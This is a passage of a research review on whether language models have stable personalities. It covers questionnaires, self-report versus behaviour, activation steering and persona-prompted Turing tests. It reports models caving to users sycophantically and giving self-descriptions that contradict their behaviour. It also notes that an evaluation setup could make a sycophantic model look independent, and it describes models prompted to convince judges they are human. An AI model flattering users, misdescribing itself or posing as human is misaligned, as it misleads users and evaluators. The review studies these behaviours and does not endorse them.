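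In human samples the items form five blocks, one for each trait, and reverse-keyed items fall at the opposite end from forward-keyed ones. None of the three models reproduced the blocks, although GPT-4 partly separated the two kinds of item. The researchers also calculated the comparative fit index, which approaches 1 as the answers come closer to the expected pattern. Psychologists usually want at least 0.95. With all five traits in the analysis, GPT-4 scored between 0.53 and 0.58 and the other two models at most 0.36. Yet alpha was at least 0.90 for GPT-4, compared with 0.87 for people, so someone who calculated only alpha would have judged GPT-4's answers excellent.

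Zierahn and colleagues tested far more models for *Personality Without Persons?*. They compared five Big Five questionnaires and used the one whose content suited language models best. Even with that questionnaire, the 244 models barely differed in their scores, and four of the five traits were almost indistinguishable, with correlations of at least .92. A model's score on any of the four would therefore account for at least about 85% of the variation in each of the others. A Big Five profile of a language model may contain little more information than two separate scores.

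Assistant training could have produced this collapse. Zierahn and colleagues compared base models with their instruction-tuned versions and found that the tuned versions scored higher on socially desirable traits. If training makes a model describe itself more favourably in general, it will shift several scores at once, and by more in some models than in others. In more recent work, according to Mainz University's November 2026 press release *Chatbots with personality?*, seven models still described themselves as more conscientious, agreeable and emotionally stable than 70 people did.

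Balanced items don't remove the tendency to give socially desirable answers. A model that describes itself favorably, whether or not it has a desire to look good, will agree with "Work hard" and disagree with "I leave my belongings around". Under the formulas for θ and *b*, those answers indicate a high level of the trait. That result may be accurate, since training a model to describe itself as considerate could also make it more considerate, but the questionnaire can't show whether it has.

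### Stability across languages and wordings

One of the older arguments against a stable personality is that a model's scores change with the language of the questionnaire. In *Do GPT Language Models Suffer From Split Personality Disorder?*, Romero, Fitz and Nakatsuma (2024) gave GPT-3 a ten-item Big Five questionnaire in ten languages. It gave 695 usable answers across nine of them and none in Russian. On a seven-point scale, its average agreeableness was 6.13 in English, 3.95 in French and 3.17 in Spanish. Romero and colleagues concluded that such models don't develop a consistent core personality, and suggested asking "how many" a language model is instead of who it is.

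GPT-3 is long out of date, and the results had other possible explanations even when it was current. The questionnaire has only two items for each trait, so one statement that sounds harsher in Spanish could lower the whole agreeableness score. The Catalan average comes from only 24 answers. Language accounted for 61 per cent of the variation in agreeableness but only 14 per cent in emotional stability. The study would be stronger if bilingual people had taken the same translations, because some of the difference may come from the questionnaire rather than the model.

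In a 2026 AAAI conference paper, Tosato and colleagues found that answers also shift within one language. Each model's earlier answers stayed in the conversation as it answered later questions. At temperature 0, the order of the questions would make no difference if each were asked in a new conversation, so the experiment shows how much a model's earlier answers affect its later ones. Including the conversation history made answers steadier for the four models with more than 50 billion parameters, but often made them much less steady for smaller models.

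The researchers also wrote 100 paraphrases of each question, and the four largest models' answers varied more across paraphrases than across different orders. Letting models reason step by step before answering usually increased the variation too, because different runs produced different justifications, which led to different answers. This result probably counts most against the hope that better reasoning would settle a model's view of itself.

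These figures are mostly for single questions, though, and a trait score on the 44-item questionnaire averages about nine answers. If each answer has a standard deviation of 0.3 and the shifts are independent, the standard deviation of the trait score is 0.3 ÷ √9 = 0.1, which is small on a five-point scale. The shifts may not be independent, since one early answer can affect many later ones, and Tosato and colleagues report that reordering the questions can change whole trait scores substantially. They also warn that large models may look steadier partly because their answers are near the end of the scale, where there is less room to vary. How much the instability matters depends a good deal on whether someone is interpreting a single answer, measuring a trait or comparing two similar models.

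### Whether factor analysis asks too much

In reply to some of this evidence, Bai and colleagues argue that confirmatory factor analysis is too strict a test of simulated personality, because human populations often fail it when researchers compare them with one another. To pass, a model would have to resemble people more closely than some groups of people resemble each other.

The evidence for the argument includes several studies of people. In one, the fit index for extraversion and openness was generally below 0.90 across countries. In another, a questionnaire's items grouped in the same way for Asian international and European American participants, but the questionnaire failed the next step of the comparison.

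The usual cut-off of 0.95 for the fit index is too strict to separate people from models. In the analysis by Sühr's team that treated each trait as a single factor, GPT-4's index was 0.78 when it could see its earlier answers, and people's was 0.79. A critic who rejected GPT-4's scores for missing the cut-off would have to reject people's too.

More detailed analyses do separate the human results from the models'. The BFI-2 divides each trait into three parts; extraversion, for example, consists of sociability, assertiveness and energy. Taking these parts into account raised the human fit index to 0.90 and lowered GPT-4's to 0.55. Adding a factor for the tendency to agree brought the human results to an acceptable level or very close to it, but for the models that calculation never reached a solution.

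Human populations may also fall short more uniformly than Bai and colleagues suggest. *Personality traits across countries* (Kajonius and Mac Giolla, 2017), the study with fit indices below 0.90, covers 130,602 people in 22 countries. It mainly concludes that countries are similar, partly because the expected pattern fitted about equally well in each. *Assessing the Structure of the Five Factor Model of Personality* (Kajonius and Johnson, 2019) found a tolerable fit among 320,128 Americans. A questionnaire that works imperfectly but similarly everywhere is still useful for comparing people, but nobody has shown that it works similarly for models.

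A simulated population only needs to resemble the human population it represents. If a model plays Swedes, researchers can compare its answers with those of real Swedes. The model would do well if the difference were smaller than the difference between real Swedes and real Americans. This comparison would keep the test while accounting for variation among people.

The traditional checks can also register gradual progress, though Bai and colleagues claim otherwise. As Flan-PaLM grew from 8 to 62 to 540 billion parameters, the average correlation between matching scales rose from 0.69 to 0.87 to 0.90, and the gap between matching and non-matching scales grew from 0.23 to 0.41 to 0.51. Even the fit index for all five traits increased from 0.24 for GPT-3.5 to 0.53 for GPT-4 when each item appeared in a new conversation. Bai and colleagues could track these figures without requiring any model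 to reach a human cut-off.

Their better answer to the missing five factors is that the biographies were thin. One character in the experiment by Sühr's team was a vegan with a marketing job who meditates and practises yoga every day. Such a person could be shy or outgoing, tidy or messy. If the descriptions leave most traits open, the model has to fill them in, and its choices may not vary as real people's traits do. But Serapio-García and colleagues used similar biographies and got much better results from PaLM models on their questionnaire, so thin biographies can't be the whole explanation.

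The reply barely affects the other findings. Simple subtraction shows that a model agrees with two opposite statements, and most people pass that test easily. People also pass Meyer and colleagues' test, with correlations between −0.69 and −0.82, whereas the models' correlations are positive. Zierahn and colleagues did find the collapse of four traits by examining factor structure, but correlations of .92 are so far from the human pattern that a more lenient cut-off wouldn't change the result. Variation between human populations also doesn't explain why one model answers the same questions differently when they are reordered.

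### What a failed questionnaire leaves open

A model's contradictory answers to a personality questionnaire don't prove that it has no lasting tendencies. Suppose a shy man has to fill in a questionnaire in a language he barely reads, and he ticks "agree" most of the time because it seems polite. His answers to opposite statements conflict, and his extraversion score depends on how many items count agreement as a sign of extraversion. He is still shy, even though the score is worthless.

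Meyer and colleagues themselves suggest that the trouble could lie in the questionnaires or in the models, which might have no stable dispositions beyond those that training produced. They warn against concluding too soon that language models have none. One alternative they describe has models judge more than 100,000 words instead of answering a questionnaire. It then separates what all models share, and any general lean in one direction, from the responses to particular words that distinguish one model from another.

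Another approach keeps the self-reports but changes the statements. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, wrote 300 items about things that chatbots do, such as refusing too much or adding disclaimers that nobody requested. Each of 25 models from 17 developers answered the items 30 times, and the answers formed five factors that Contreras had not specified in advance. The alphas were at least .930. When Contreras checked whether the factors replicated, an index of how closely they matched was at least .957, where 1 is a perfect match. A tendency to agree could explain the high alphas but not the five factors, because it would produce only one general factor.

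This is good evidence that models' descriptions of themselves have a structure that the Big Five questionnaires miss. It also makes it hard to maintain that models' self-reports are just noise. But the structure may exist only in the descriptions, because Contreras found a gap between what the models reported and how they behaved. For example, a model could have learned that chatbots that refuse too much also add disclaimers, and rated itself accordingly, without doing either very often.

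## Evidence from behaviour and from inside the model

Researchers can look for stable dispositions in a language model without relying on what it writes about itself. They can set it tasks and record what it does, ask people to rate its replies, or examine the numbers it computes while it writes. Comparing the results with questionnaire scores shows whether the scores predict behaviour.

### Self-reports and behavioural tasks

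*The Personality Illusion* (Han, Kocielnik and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 models trained as assistants. Each model completed questionnaires on the Big Five traits and self-regulation, then did several tasks adapted from experiments on people. One task was a card game that measures risk-taking, in which the player decides how many of 32 cards to turn over, knowing that good cards earn points and bad ones lose them. To measure sycophancy, the researchers gave each model moral dilemmas, then presented them again with a user's opposing opinion and counted how often the model switched sides. Other tasks measured how well a model's confidence matched its accuracy, and whether it linked social groups with flattering or unflattering words.

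The scores predicted very little about how the models behaved on the tasks. Only about 24 per cent of the associations between a trait and a task were statistically significant, and of those, 52 per cent went in the direction that research on people would suggest, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance. Telling models to be agreeable greatly raised their self-reported agreeableness but had only weak and inconsistent effects on how often they gave in to the user.

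The correlations are hard to interpret for two reasons. First, broad traits predict single acts poorly in people too. Second, the analysis compared runs of the same model, under 27 combinations of system prompt, temperature and random seed, to see whether runs with higher scores showed more of the behaviour. A model with a perfectly steady trait would score and act the same in every run, leaving no variation to correlate. A missing correlation could therefore mean that the model has no disposition or that it has a very stable one. The experiment with the agreeable persona avoids this problem because it used a prompt to create the variation, so it is better evidence of a gap between models' self-reports and their behaviour.

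### Questions about a specific act

Several of the same researchers then tried questions about the behaviour itself. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (Kocielnik, Han and colleagues, 2026) used the Theory of Planned Behavior, a psychological theory that people act on their intentions, which depend on their attitudes, the social pressure they feel and how much control they think they have. A Big Five item might be "I see myself as someone who is cautious", whereas the corresponding item here is about flipping cards carefully in this game. In people, stated intentions correlate with behaviour at about .47, while broad traits rarely correlate with it above .20.

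The study covered 11 models and four tasks: the card game, sycophancy, honesty about confidence, and implicit bias. For each task, the models answered questions about two policies, such as relying on their own judgment or deferring when uncertain. With 27 combinations of settings and two policies, each model had about 54 runs per task. Half of the experiment put the questionnaire and the task in one conversation, so the model could see its answers when it acted, and the other half put them in separate conversations. Neither prompt told the model to be consistent.

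When the questions and tasks were in the same conversation, the specific questions predicted behaviour about as well as they do in people. The correlation between answers and behaviour averaged +0.40 across the three tasks other than implicit bias. For each of those tasks, the best Big Five trait had a correlation of only +0.06 or +0.07, which was indistinguishable from zero. Three of the 88 combinations of model, task and Big Five trait reached statistical significance, fewer than the roughly four expected by chance, and two of the three correlations were in the opposite direction from the one predicted.

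The comparison favours the specific questions by design. They named a policy, and the researchers scored behaviour by how well it fitted that policy, while the Big Five items mentioned neither the task nor the policy. Kocielnik and colleagues acknowledge this and reply that they wanted to test specificity. That is a fair reply if the aim is to predict what a model will do in a known task. But the result is then weak evidence about whether models have broad traits, particularly since these correlations again compare runs of the same model. When the researchers compared the 11 models with one another, those with higher average neuroticism took fewer risks, as one would expect of people. But models that described themselves as more open showed more implicit bias, the opposite of what one would expect. Eleven models are too few for either result to be strong evidence.

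### Why some links survive a new conversation

Separating the questionnaire from the task had very different effects on the four behaviours. The first two columns of figures give the correlation between what models reported and what they did. The last column shows how closely a model's behaviour matched across the two arrangements.

| Task | One conversation | Separate conversations | Consistency of behaviour |
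|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty about confidence | +0.67 | +0.53 | +0.45 |
| Sycophancy | +0.47 | −0.07 | −0.02 |
| Risk-taking | +0.22 | +0.12 | +0.41 |
| Implicit bias | −0.59 | −0.66 | +0.98 |

Sycophancy is the clearest case in which the link between self-reports and behaviour depended on the conversation. Models gave fairly similar answers about sycophancy whether the task followed in the same conversation or a new one, but their behaviour changed. Several models almost never gave in to the user when their endorsement of independent judgment was still in view, yet gave in 75 to 100 per cent of the time when they started the task in a new conversation. The questionnaire had worked as a kind of instruction. A safety check that asked a model about sycophancy and then tested it in the same conversation could therefore make a very sycophantic model look independent.

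The link for honesty mostly survived, and Kocielnik and colleagues think this is because training has shaped both how a model describes its confidence and how it adjusts that confidence. That is plausible, but a few models account for much of the result. Across all the tasks, only Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.3 70B kept a clearly positive link in separate conversations. Qwen3 235B's link fell from +0.72 to −0.14, although it had been the only model in the 2025 study whose traits matched behaviour more often than chance.

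Implicit bias barely changed between conversations, but the correlation between stated intention and behaviour was negative. The researchers compare this with people who try hard to suppress a prejudice and end up showing it more. The scoring method may be a simpler explanation. Suppose a model always shows the same bias, and says that it intends to follow an "unbiased" policy much more than a "fast and intuitive" one. Its behaviour will fit the unbiased policy badly and the intuitive policy well, so stated intention and fit will correlate negatively even if the intention has no effect on the bias. When the researchers compared matched runs using the raw bias scores, the correlation was only 0.16. The evidence still seems to show that models say they will avoid stereotypes and then produce them, whatever else is in the conversation.

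That is a stable disposition, and it appears in the models' behaviour despite their self-reports. Sycophancy may be one too. A model that defers to users unless it has just endorsed independence responds to its situation in a regular way, which is all that interactionists require of a trait. The correlation with self-reports disappeared, but the tendency to defer in a new conversation was strong.

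Kocielnik and colleagues also gave the models 30 different characters to play, to test whether a definite identity would link their self-reports to their behaviour. The self-reports became more consistent between conversations in three-quarters of the combinations of model and task. But in models where the link between self-reports and behaviour had been lost, playing a character did not restore it.

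### What observers can see

Contreras, whose 300 questionnaire items describe things that chatbots do, collected samples of the models' behaviour to compare with their answers. He gave each of the 25 models 20 ordinary requests, five times each, which produced 2,500 replies. A panel of 151 people rated 300 of the replies on the five factors found in the questionnaire data: responsiveness, deference, guardedness, boldness and verbosity. Three language models rated all 2,500.

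Human and model judges broadly agreed on how the models differed in traits such as guardedness and boldness, with an average correlation of .51. The models' descriptions of themselves correlated with the human ratings at only .09 (confidence interval −.07 to .18). The questionnaire's items were about chatbot behaviour, so the usual complaint that Big Five items don't suit machines can't explain the gap.

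Inconsistent human ratings could hide a real relationship. If a set of ratings has reliability *R*, even a perfect predictor can only be expected to correlate with it at

maximum correlation = √*R*

For guardedness, *R* was .62, so the maximum possible correlation was about .79. The observed correlation was −.14, far lower than noisy ratings could explain. Llama 4 Maverick described itself as slightly less guarded than the average model, while people rated it nearly two standard deviations more guarded than average. Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as about two standard deviations less guarded than average, while people rated it slightly more guarded than average.

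Verbosity did better. Its reliability was only .31, so the highest correlation possible was about .56, and the observed correlation was .40. With only 25 models, that estimate is uncertain. Self-reported verbosity hardly predicted how many words a model wrote (.12), and it seems closer to how much unrequested material people notice.

These ratings are good evidence that models differ in ways their self-descriptions miss. Strangers who read a few dozen replies and AI judges built by other companies ranked the models similarly for guardedness, with a correlation of .63. People can also misjudge themselves. Someone may sincerely believe they are patient when a colleague knows they are abrupt. Training may have shaped how a model writes about itself separately from how it handles requests.

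Contreras found a reason to be wary of model judges too. On responsiveness, self-reports correlated at .53 with the judges' ratings but at only .18 with people's, so someone who checked a questionnaire only against a model judge could conclude that it worked. The difference was only narrowly statistically significant, so it may not hold up in a larger sample.

Twenty requests are a small sample of what chatbots do. The format of the questions may also be part of the problem. One format gave the models statements to agree with, and the other gave them short scenarios to choose from. Both covered the same tendencies, but they ranked the models in unrelated orders. So the study casts at least as much doubt on questionnaires as on models' ability to describe themselves.

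Tests of attitudes show a similar gap between scores and behaviour. In *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, a paper from the 2026 EACL conference on computational linguistics, Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025) gave 17 models standard tests of sexism, racism and moral values. The scores related to one another much as they do in people, with a correlation of .47 between racism and sexism, for example. The researchers then had the models write reference letters for men and women, recommend neighbourhoods to Black and white users moving to American cities, and advise on moral dilemmas. Correlations between test scores and behaviour in these tasks ranged from weakly positive to strongly negative. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored low on sexism, but its letters for women were full of words about warmth and generosity, which can count against an applicant for a management job.

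One explanation is that a blunt item such as "Women are too easily offended" triggers safety training that a request for a letter doesn't. But the negative correlations may also partly reflect a poor match between test and task, since each test had only one matching task, and holding the beliefs on the sexism scale isn't obviously the same thing as avoiding warm adjectives. Either way, sensible correlations between questionnaires didn't guarantee that any of them predicted behaviour, and Jung and colleagues conclude that researchers shouldn't apply human tests to models without adapting them.

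### Finding a trait in a model's activations

A language model processes text in layers, and each layer turns the text so far into a long list of numbers, called activations. We can treat the list as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. If the points for replies with a trait tend to lie on one side of the space and the points for replies without it on the other, the line from one group to the other gives a direction for the trait.

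The usual method is to have the model answer the same questions under two opposite prompts, one telling it to show the trait and one telling it to avoid it. Researchers average the activations in each condition and subtract:

trait direction = (average with the trait) − (average without it)

Suppose a layer had only two numbers, and they averaged (3, 1) for warm replies and (1, 1) for cold ones. Subtracting the cold average from the warm one gives the direction (2, 0), so only the first number tracks warmth. A new reply at (2.5, 4) would count as fairly warm. Researchers call such a direction a persona vector. According to *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026), the 2025 work that introduced the term found directions for sycophancy, for a tendency to make things up and for ethical alignment, and could use them to detect when further training had changed a model's character.

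*Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs* applies a similar idea to the Big Five. Two researchers had Llama 3.3 70B answer a 50-item questionnaire as each of 406 fictional characters. As Tony Soprano, the model disagreed with "I feel little concern for others", while as Logan Roy from *Succession* it strongly agreed. The researchers then gave the model descriptions of the characters and ten unrelated questions, and used regression to find the direction in its activations that best predicted each trait score. The directions also separated adjectives for opposite ends of each trait, even though the adjectives hadn't been used to find them. This is good evidence that the model represents the traits in some general way. But a model can represent a trait without having it, just as a novelist can describe agreeable people without being agreeable.

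### Changing a direction and watching what happens

To find out whether a direction affects behaviour, researchers add it to the activations while the model is writing. This is called steering:

new activations = old activations + α × (trait direction)

A positive α should strengthen the trait and a negative one should weaken it. In the two-number example, steering a neutral reply at (2, 1) with α = 0.5 moves it to (3, 1), where the warm replies were. If the next sentences come out warmer, the direction has some causal influence on them and isn't merely correlated with warm writing.

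Steering often works. In *PERSONA* (2026), ratings of how strongly replies showed a trait rose steadily as α increased. But traits that conflict with safety training, such as self-interest, hardly appeared even under strong steering, which suggests that training leaves some tendencies much harder to shift than others.

The Big Five directions had a more limited effect. *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs* had Llama pick the five statements that suited it best from a list of ten, half typical of extraverts and half of introverts. Steering along the extraversion direction reliably changed its choices, but it had little influence on free writing, and a little extra context in the prompt could cancel the effect. With α above 0.4 or below −0.4, the replies became gibberish. Steering changed which statements the model chose about itself much more than how it wrote, which looks a lot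 like the gap between self-report and behaviour.

A rating of a model's tone is also weak evidence of how it is disposed to act. *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026) describes a better check, in which researchers steer a model and record how much money it shares or whether it cooperates with another player. If steering along a direction made the model sound generous but didn't change its offers, that direction would only be one for generous language.

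### The default character

To score a model's intrinsic personality, Ma, Zhang and Weng (2026), in *Stable and Explainable Personality Trait Evaluation in Large Language Models*, locate its neutral activations on the line between the two extremes of a trait. A model judge first scores replies written under the prompts for and against the trait, from 0 to 100. The estimate for the default state is then

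trait score = low score + *c* × (high score − low score)

where *c* is how far the neutral activations lie along the line, from 0 at the low end to 1 at the high end. If the low score is 20, the high score is 90 and *c* is 0.6, the estimate is 20 + 0.6 × 70 = 62. Ma and colleagues found that these scores changed much less than questionnaire scores when they reworded the prompts. That deals with one of the main complaints about questionnaires, but the calculation assumes that the trait increases evenly along the line, and it depends on the judge's ratings of two exaggerated performances. It would be more convincing if the scores also predicted how people rated the model's ordinary replies.

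Lu and colleagues studied the default character as a whole. They had three open models (Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B) answer 240 questions in each of 275 roles, from consultant and tutor to ghost and leviathan. They averaged the activations for each role and calculated the main dimensions along which the roles differed. In all three models, the largest dimension ran from fantastical characters at one end to roles such as reviewer and analyst at the other. The default assistant was not used to calculate this dimension, but it fell almost exactly at the reviewer and analyst end. On the other main dimensions it was somewhere in the middle.

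The researchers then defined an "Assistant Axis", the average default activations minus the average for the roles, and steered the models along it. When Qwen was playing an economist and they asked where it came from, it normally named the company that developed it. When they steered it away from the assistant end, it said it had been born in São Paulo. Steering towards the assistant end made the models less likely to go along with prompts that gave them a harmful persona. Limiting how far activations could move from their usual range cut harmful replies to such prompts by nearly 60 per cent, with no loss on tests of ability.

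In models without assistant training, the axis also made the text more likely to be in the voice of helpful professionals such as therapists and consultants, so the assistant seems to be built partly from human characters that the model had already learned. Shanahan and colleagues could take this as support for their view that the assistant is one more role. But this role has a fixed and measurable place, and the three models had different versions of it. The traits closest to the default were calm and methodical for Gemma, pensive and meticulous for Qwen, and patient and diplomatic for Llama. *Many Are My Names* (2026), a study of one small Gemma model, found that assigned personas grew more distinct from the assistant in later layers by adding features for immersion and for the particular character.

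The default character isn't very stable. In simulated conversations, the models stayed near the assistant end of the axis while helping with code or editing, and drifted away when users described emotional distress or pressed them about their own nature. The user's latest message accounted for 53 to 77 per cent of the variation in the model's position. This again looks more like regular responses to particular situations than a trait that appears in all of them.

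Long conversations give evidence both for and against a stable personality. In *The Governance of Human-LLM Interaction* (2026), models told to be sarcastic became less hostile over 100 turns, and models told to be cold became warmer. Each moved towards its own usual manner, which suggests that it had a default to return to as the instruction's effect weakened. But *ContextEcho* (2026) tested 23 models from ten organizations in long coding sessions and found that many drifted from their defaults. Some changed almost at once, and one hardly changed. A single reminder largely restored the usual manner. A model can evidently have a recognizable default and still drift from it during ordinary work.

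### Intrinsic personality as an empirical question

These studies count against Bai and colleagues' claim that whether models have human-like psychological structures is a metaphysical question, at least if a structure means something that produces regular behaviour. The studies tested predictions that could have failed. Human raters might have disagreed about which models were guarded, the default assistant might have landed anywhere among the 275 roles, and adding the extraversion direction might have changed nothing. Some predictions did fail, including most of those based on Big Five scores.

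Steering also provides the kind of evidence that a causal account of validity requires, because it changes a suspected cause without changing the prompt. It doesn't yet show that a personality test measures that cause. To show that, researchers would need to find a single direction that influences both the test answers and the behaviour, and that normally makes models differ. They could measure two open models that people rate very differently for guardedness along a guardedness direction, then test whether shifting one to the other's position made people rate them alike. If it did, that would connect the differences people observe with something inside the models.

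Researchers have technical reasons to be cautious about any particular direction. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) cites a proof that steering directions aren't uniquely identifiable, which means roughly that different directions can fit the same observed behaviour equally well. Researchers also disagree about whether the five traits have separate directions. The study of 406 characters found little overlap between the directions, while *Activation Steering with Jungian Cognitive Functions* (2026) cites work in which they depended on one another. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) describes persona vectors as a summary of what the model represents, not a full account of the mechanism. This research needs access to a model's activations, so outside researchers mostly use open models. Lu and colleagues note that none of the three models they studied was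 a frontier model.

None of this evidence shows that a model has a mind. A direction in a model's activations could make its replies calmer without the model feeling calm, and Searle would regard that direction as another part of the program.

Steering gives a new reason to distrust what models say about their inner lives. In one of Lu's conversations, a user kept insisting that Qwen was more than a pattern-matcher. As Qwen drifted away from the assistant end of the axis, it went from hedging to telling the user they were "touching the edges of something real". When the researchers replayed the user's messages and kept the activations within the normal range, Qwen went on hedging. The intervention changed what Qwen wrote about its awareness, but neither set of replies is good evidence of whether it was aware of anything.

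## Evidence from human judges in Turing tests

Most researchers who have recently run Turing tests tell the model what kind of human to be. Some have tested the same model with and without that instruction, or with several different characters, which shows how much the judges' verdicts depend on the model and how much on the character.

### The same model with and without a character

The fullest comparison is in Jones and Bergen's *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (2026), whose results were first released as a preprint in 2025. Jones and Bergen ran 1,023 games with 126 undergraduates in San Diego and 158 people recruited online. In each game, an interrogator messaged a person and a machine at the same time, on a split screen, and then had to say which was the person. Games lasted up to five minutes and had a median of eight messages. The researchers delayed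 the machines' replies so their speed wouldn't give them away.

The machines were GPT-4.5, GPT-4o, Meta's LLaMA 3.1 405B and the 1960s program ELIZA. In the minimal prompt, Jones and Bergen told a language model that it was about to take part in a Turing test and added, "Your goal is to convince the interrogator that you are a human." They also gave it recent news and facts the human players would know, such as which psychology courses were running. In the persona prompt, they added a character, an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. They chose this character because it had done best in a preliminary study of five prompts and seven models.

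The table shows how often interrogators judged the machine to be the human. Guessing would give a figure of about 50 per cent.

| Machine | Undergraduates | Online participants | All games |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with the character | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMA with the character | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMA without it | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without it | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
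| GPT-4o without it | 17% | 25% | 21% |

Giving GPT-4.5 a character to play doubled its success rate. Without the character, it did not do significantly better than ELIZA in either group, although it still had instructions to seem human in a Turing test.

Jones and Bergen count a machine as passing if interrogators don't identify the person significantly more often than chance. This rule is lenient when there are few games. LLaMA with the character won 49 of 108 games against undergraduates, which counts as a pass, but a true success rate of about 36 per cent would also fit the data. By the same rule, GPT-4.5 passed with online participants even without the character. GPT-4.5's 73 per cent win rate with the character doesn't have this problem, because interrogators in both groups chose it over a real person significantly more often than chance.

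Jones and Bergen explain that a machine can be more convincing than a person because interrogators compare each player with their own idea of how people and machines write, and a model can fit their idea of a person better than many people do. They suggest that the human players might have done as well as the model if they had also been told to play an introverted 19-year-old.

### What the judges went by

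Jones and Bergen's interrogators asked questions like Turing's, about knowledge or reasoning, in only 12 per cent of games. They made small talk in 61 per cent and asked about opinions, feelings, humour or experiences in 50 per cent. When they explained their verdicts, they most often mentioned a player's writing style (27 per cent) or how the conversation flowed (23 per cent). Some who mistook ELIZA for a person thought it was too sarcastic or rude to be an AI.

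The character a machine displayed therefore affected whether people thought it was human. But these judgments also reflect stereotypes about machines. Someone who expects every chatbot to be polite will take rudeness as a sign that they are talking to a human, and may change their mind after using a few rude chatbots.

Judges can also miss real differences between human and model writing. Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond pass or fail*, showed more than 3,800 people pairs of short written answers to questions about stories involving deception or irony, one by a person and one by a GPT model. A simple statistical classifier using features such as punctuation, typos and length could tell GPT-5's answers from people's with 92.5 per cent accuracy. People asked to pick the human answer did only slightly better than chance, while GPT-5 did far better at the same task. The study used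 single answers rather than conversations, but it shows that a model with distinctive habits can pass because judges fail to notice them.

Jones and Bergen didn't ask how introverted their character seemed. *Implicit Perception of Differences between NLP‐Produced and Human‐Produced Language* reports an earlier experiment in which 20 people rated the speaker's Big Five traits in eight chats by Google's chatbot Meena and eight by different people. The agreeableness ratings varied more for Meena's chats than for the human ones, even though one chatbot produced them all. Meena is much older than the models in current use, so the result is weak evidence about them, but the method has judges rate a trait instead of deciding whether the speaker is human.

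### Varying agreeableness

In *AI-Driven Agents with Prompts Designed for High Agreeableness*, León-Domínguez, Flores-Flores and colleagues (2024) directly changed one Big Five trait, agreeableness. They had GPT-4o play three young people from Monterrey, Mexico, and put ratings for nine agreeableness items from a standard questionnaire into the prompts. Valentina was disagreeable, Emilia neutral and Camila agreeable. Each of 102 students talked to each character for five minutes.

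The students judged Valentina to be human 52 per cent of the time, Emilia 57 per cent and Camila 64 per cent. The researchers had predicted this order, but differences of this size would arise by chance fairly often (*p* = 0.23). When the students had to pick the most humanlike of the three, 49 chose Camila, 30 Valentina and 23 Emilia. Camila's lead was statistically significant. Valentina's second place makes it hard to argue that characters simply seem more human as they become more agreeable.

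Each character also had her own life story, so the students may have liked something else about Camila. Her settings weren't very agreeable either. The prompt rated her 4 out of 5 both for finding fault with others and for being cold and aloof. Both items count against agreeableness, so her average across the nine items is 3.6, compared with 3 for Emilia. Because all three players were machines, we can't tell how often these students would have recognized a real person.

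The pilot study is more informative about personality. Fifty other students rated Valentina as clearly less agreeable than Emilia or Camila. The same model could seem pleasant or unpleasant depending on a few lines in its prompt.

Mei and colleagues (2024) used no interrogators in *A Turing test of whether AI chatbots are behaviorally similar to humans*. They gave versions of ChatGPT a Big Five questionnaire and economic games involving trust, fairness, risk and cooperation, and compared the results with those of tens of thousands of people from more than 50 countries. They found GPT-4 statistically indistinguishable from a randomly chosen person. Where its behaviour differed from the average, it tended to be more generous and cooperative. The games are a useful addition to the questionnaire because they record choices rather than self-descriptions. But people vary so much that falling within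 the human range is a fairly easy test, and a model could pass it without showing the same traits in both its answers and its choices.

### Longer games and conflicting results

Five minutes, divided between two conversations, gave interrogators little time to tell the person from the machine, so Jones and Bergen ran 396 more games, each lasting exactly 15 minutes, with 205 online participants. OpenAI had retired GPT-4.5 by then, so Jones and Bergen gave GPT-5 the same character to play. Interrogators judged GPT-5 to be the human in 59 per cent of games, LLaMA in 56 per cent and ELIZA in 17 per cent. The two language models could evidently sustain the character for 15 minutes. Jones and Bergen didn't run the longer games without the character, so we don't know whether GPT-5 needed it as much as GPT-4.5 had.

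In May 2026, Segersven and Henttonen ran a Turing test in Finnish with ChatGPT 5.2 (*Cultural Competence in Context*, 2026). They predicted that the model would fail, partly because it had probably been trained on much less Finnish than English and partly because everyday Finnish differs considerably from formal Finnish. Each of the 36 players was judge and respondent at the same time, and games lasted 30 to 100 minutes. Of the final verdicts, 17 were right, 16 were wrong, and three did not count because the judge was too unsure. The model therefore passed under the rule they had registered in advance. But with so few verdicts, judges with a true accuracy of about two-thirds could easily have produced the same result.

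Segersven and Henttonen wanted to keep their own ideas about Finns out of the prompt, so they described the experiment to the model and asked it to write the prompt itself. The result described a Finn aged 18 to 35 who types quickly on a phone, forgets details and is sometimes evasive. It also included warnings against lists, overly balanced arguments and "continual friendly validation". These habits are typical of assistants, so the instructions for seeming human were partly instructions to suppress the model's default style.

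Players who relied on language were often fooled. In 23 judgments, they cited colloquial Finnish as a sign of a human author. Two of those judgments were right and 15 were wrong. Players did better when they looked for memories, tastes and other signs of a personal life.

Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues (2026), in *A Rigorous Turing Test*, got the opposite result from GPT-4 Turbo, an older model. Their co-author Proudfoot holds that intelligence depends partly on how observers respond. The games had no time limit, and interrogators identified the machine in 36 of 37. The researchers also ran Turing's original game with a man and a woman, in which interrogators were right in only 16 of 37 games. On their reading of Turing, a machine has to be about as hard to detect as the man, so GPT-4 Turbo failed badly.

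Temtsin and colleagues' own data give little support to their suggestion that short time limits may explain why other researchers' models passed. The length of a game didn't predict whether the interrogator was right. Their games with the machine averaged about 14 minutes, nearly the same as Jones and Bergen's longer games, and the Finnish games were even longer.

The model's age and the character it was given are both more likely explanations. Temtsin and colleagues told GPT-4 Turbo to play a student in New Zealand who answers formally, in at most two sentences, and seldom asks questions. Formal language is a strange choice, since slang and colloquial Finnish have fooled many judges. Separating the two explanations would require testing both models with both characters on the same judges.

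### Passing for a particular person

To pass these tests, a character only had to seem human to the judges. Brunet (2026) points out in *Identity from the Outside* that a fictional persona can do this without resembling anyone in particular. Whether it resembles a given individual is a separate question, best judged by someone who knows that person.

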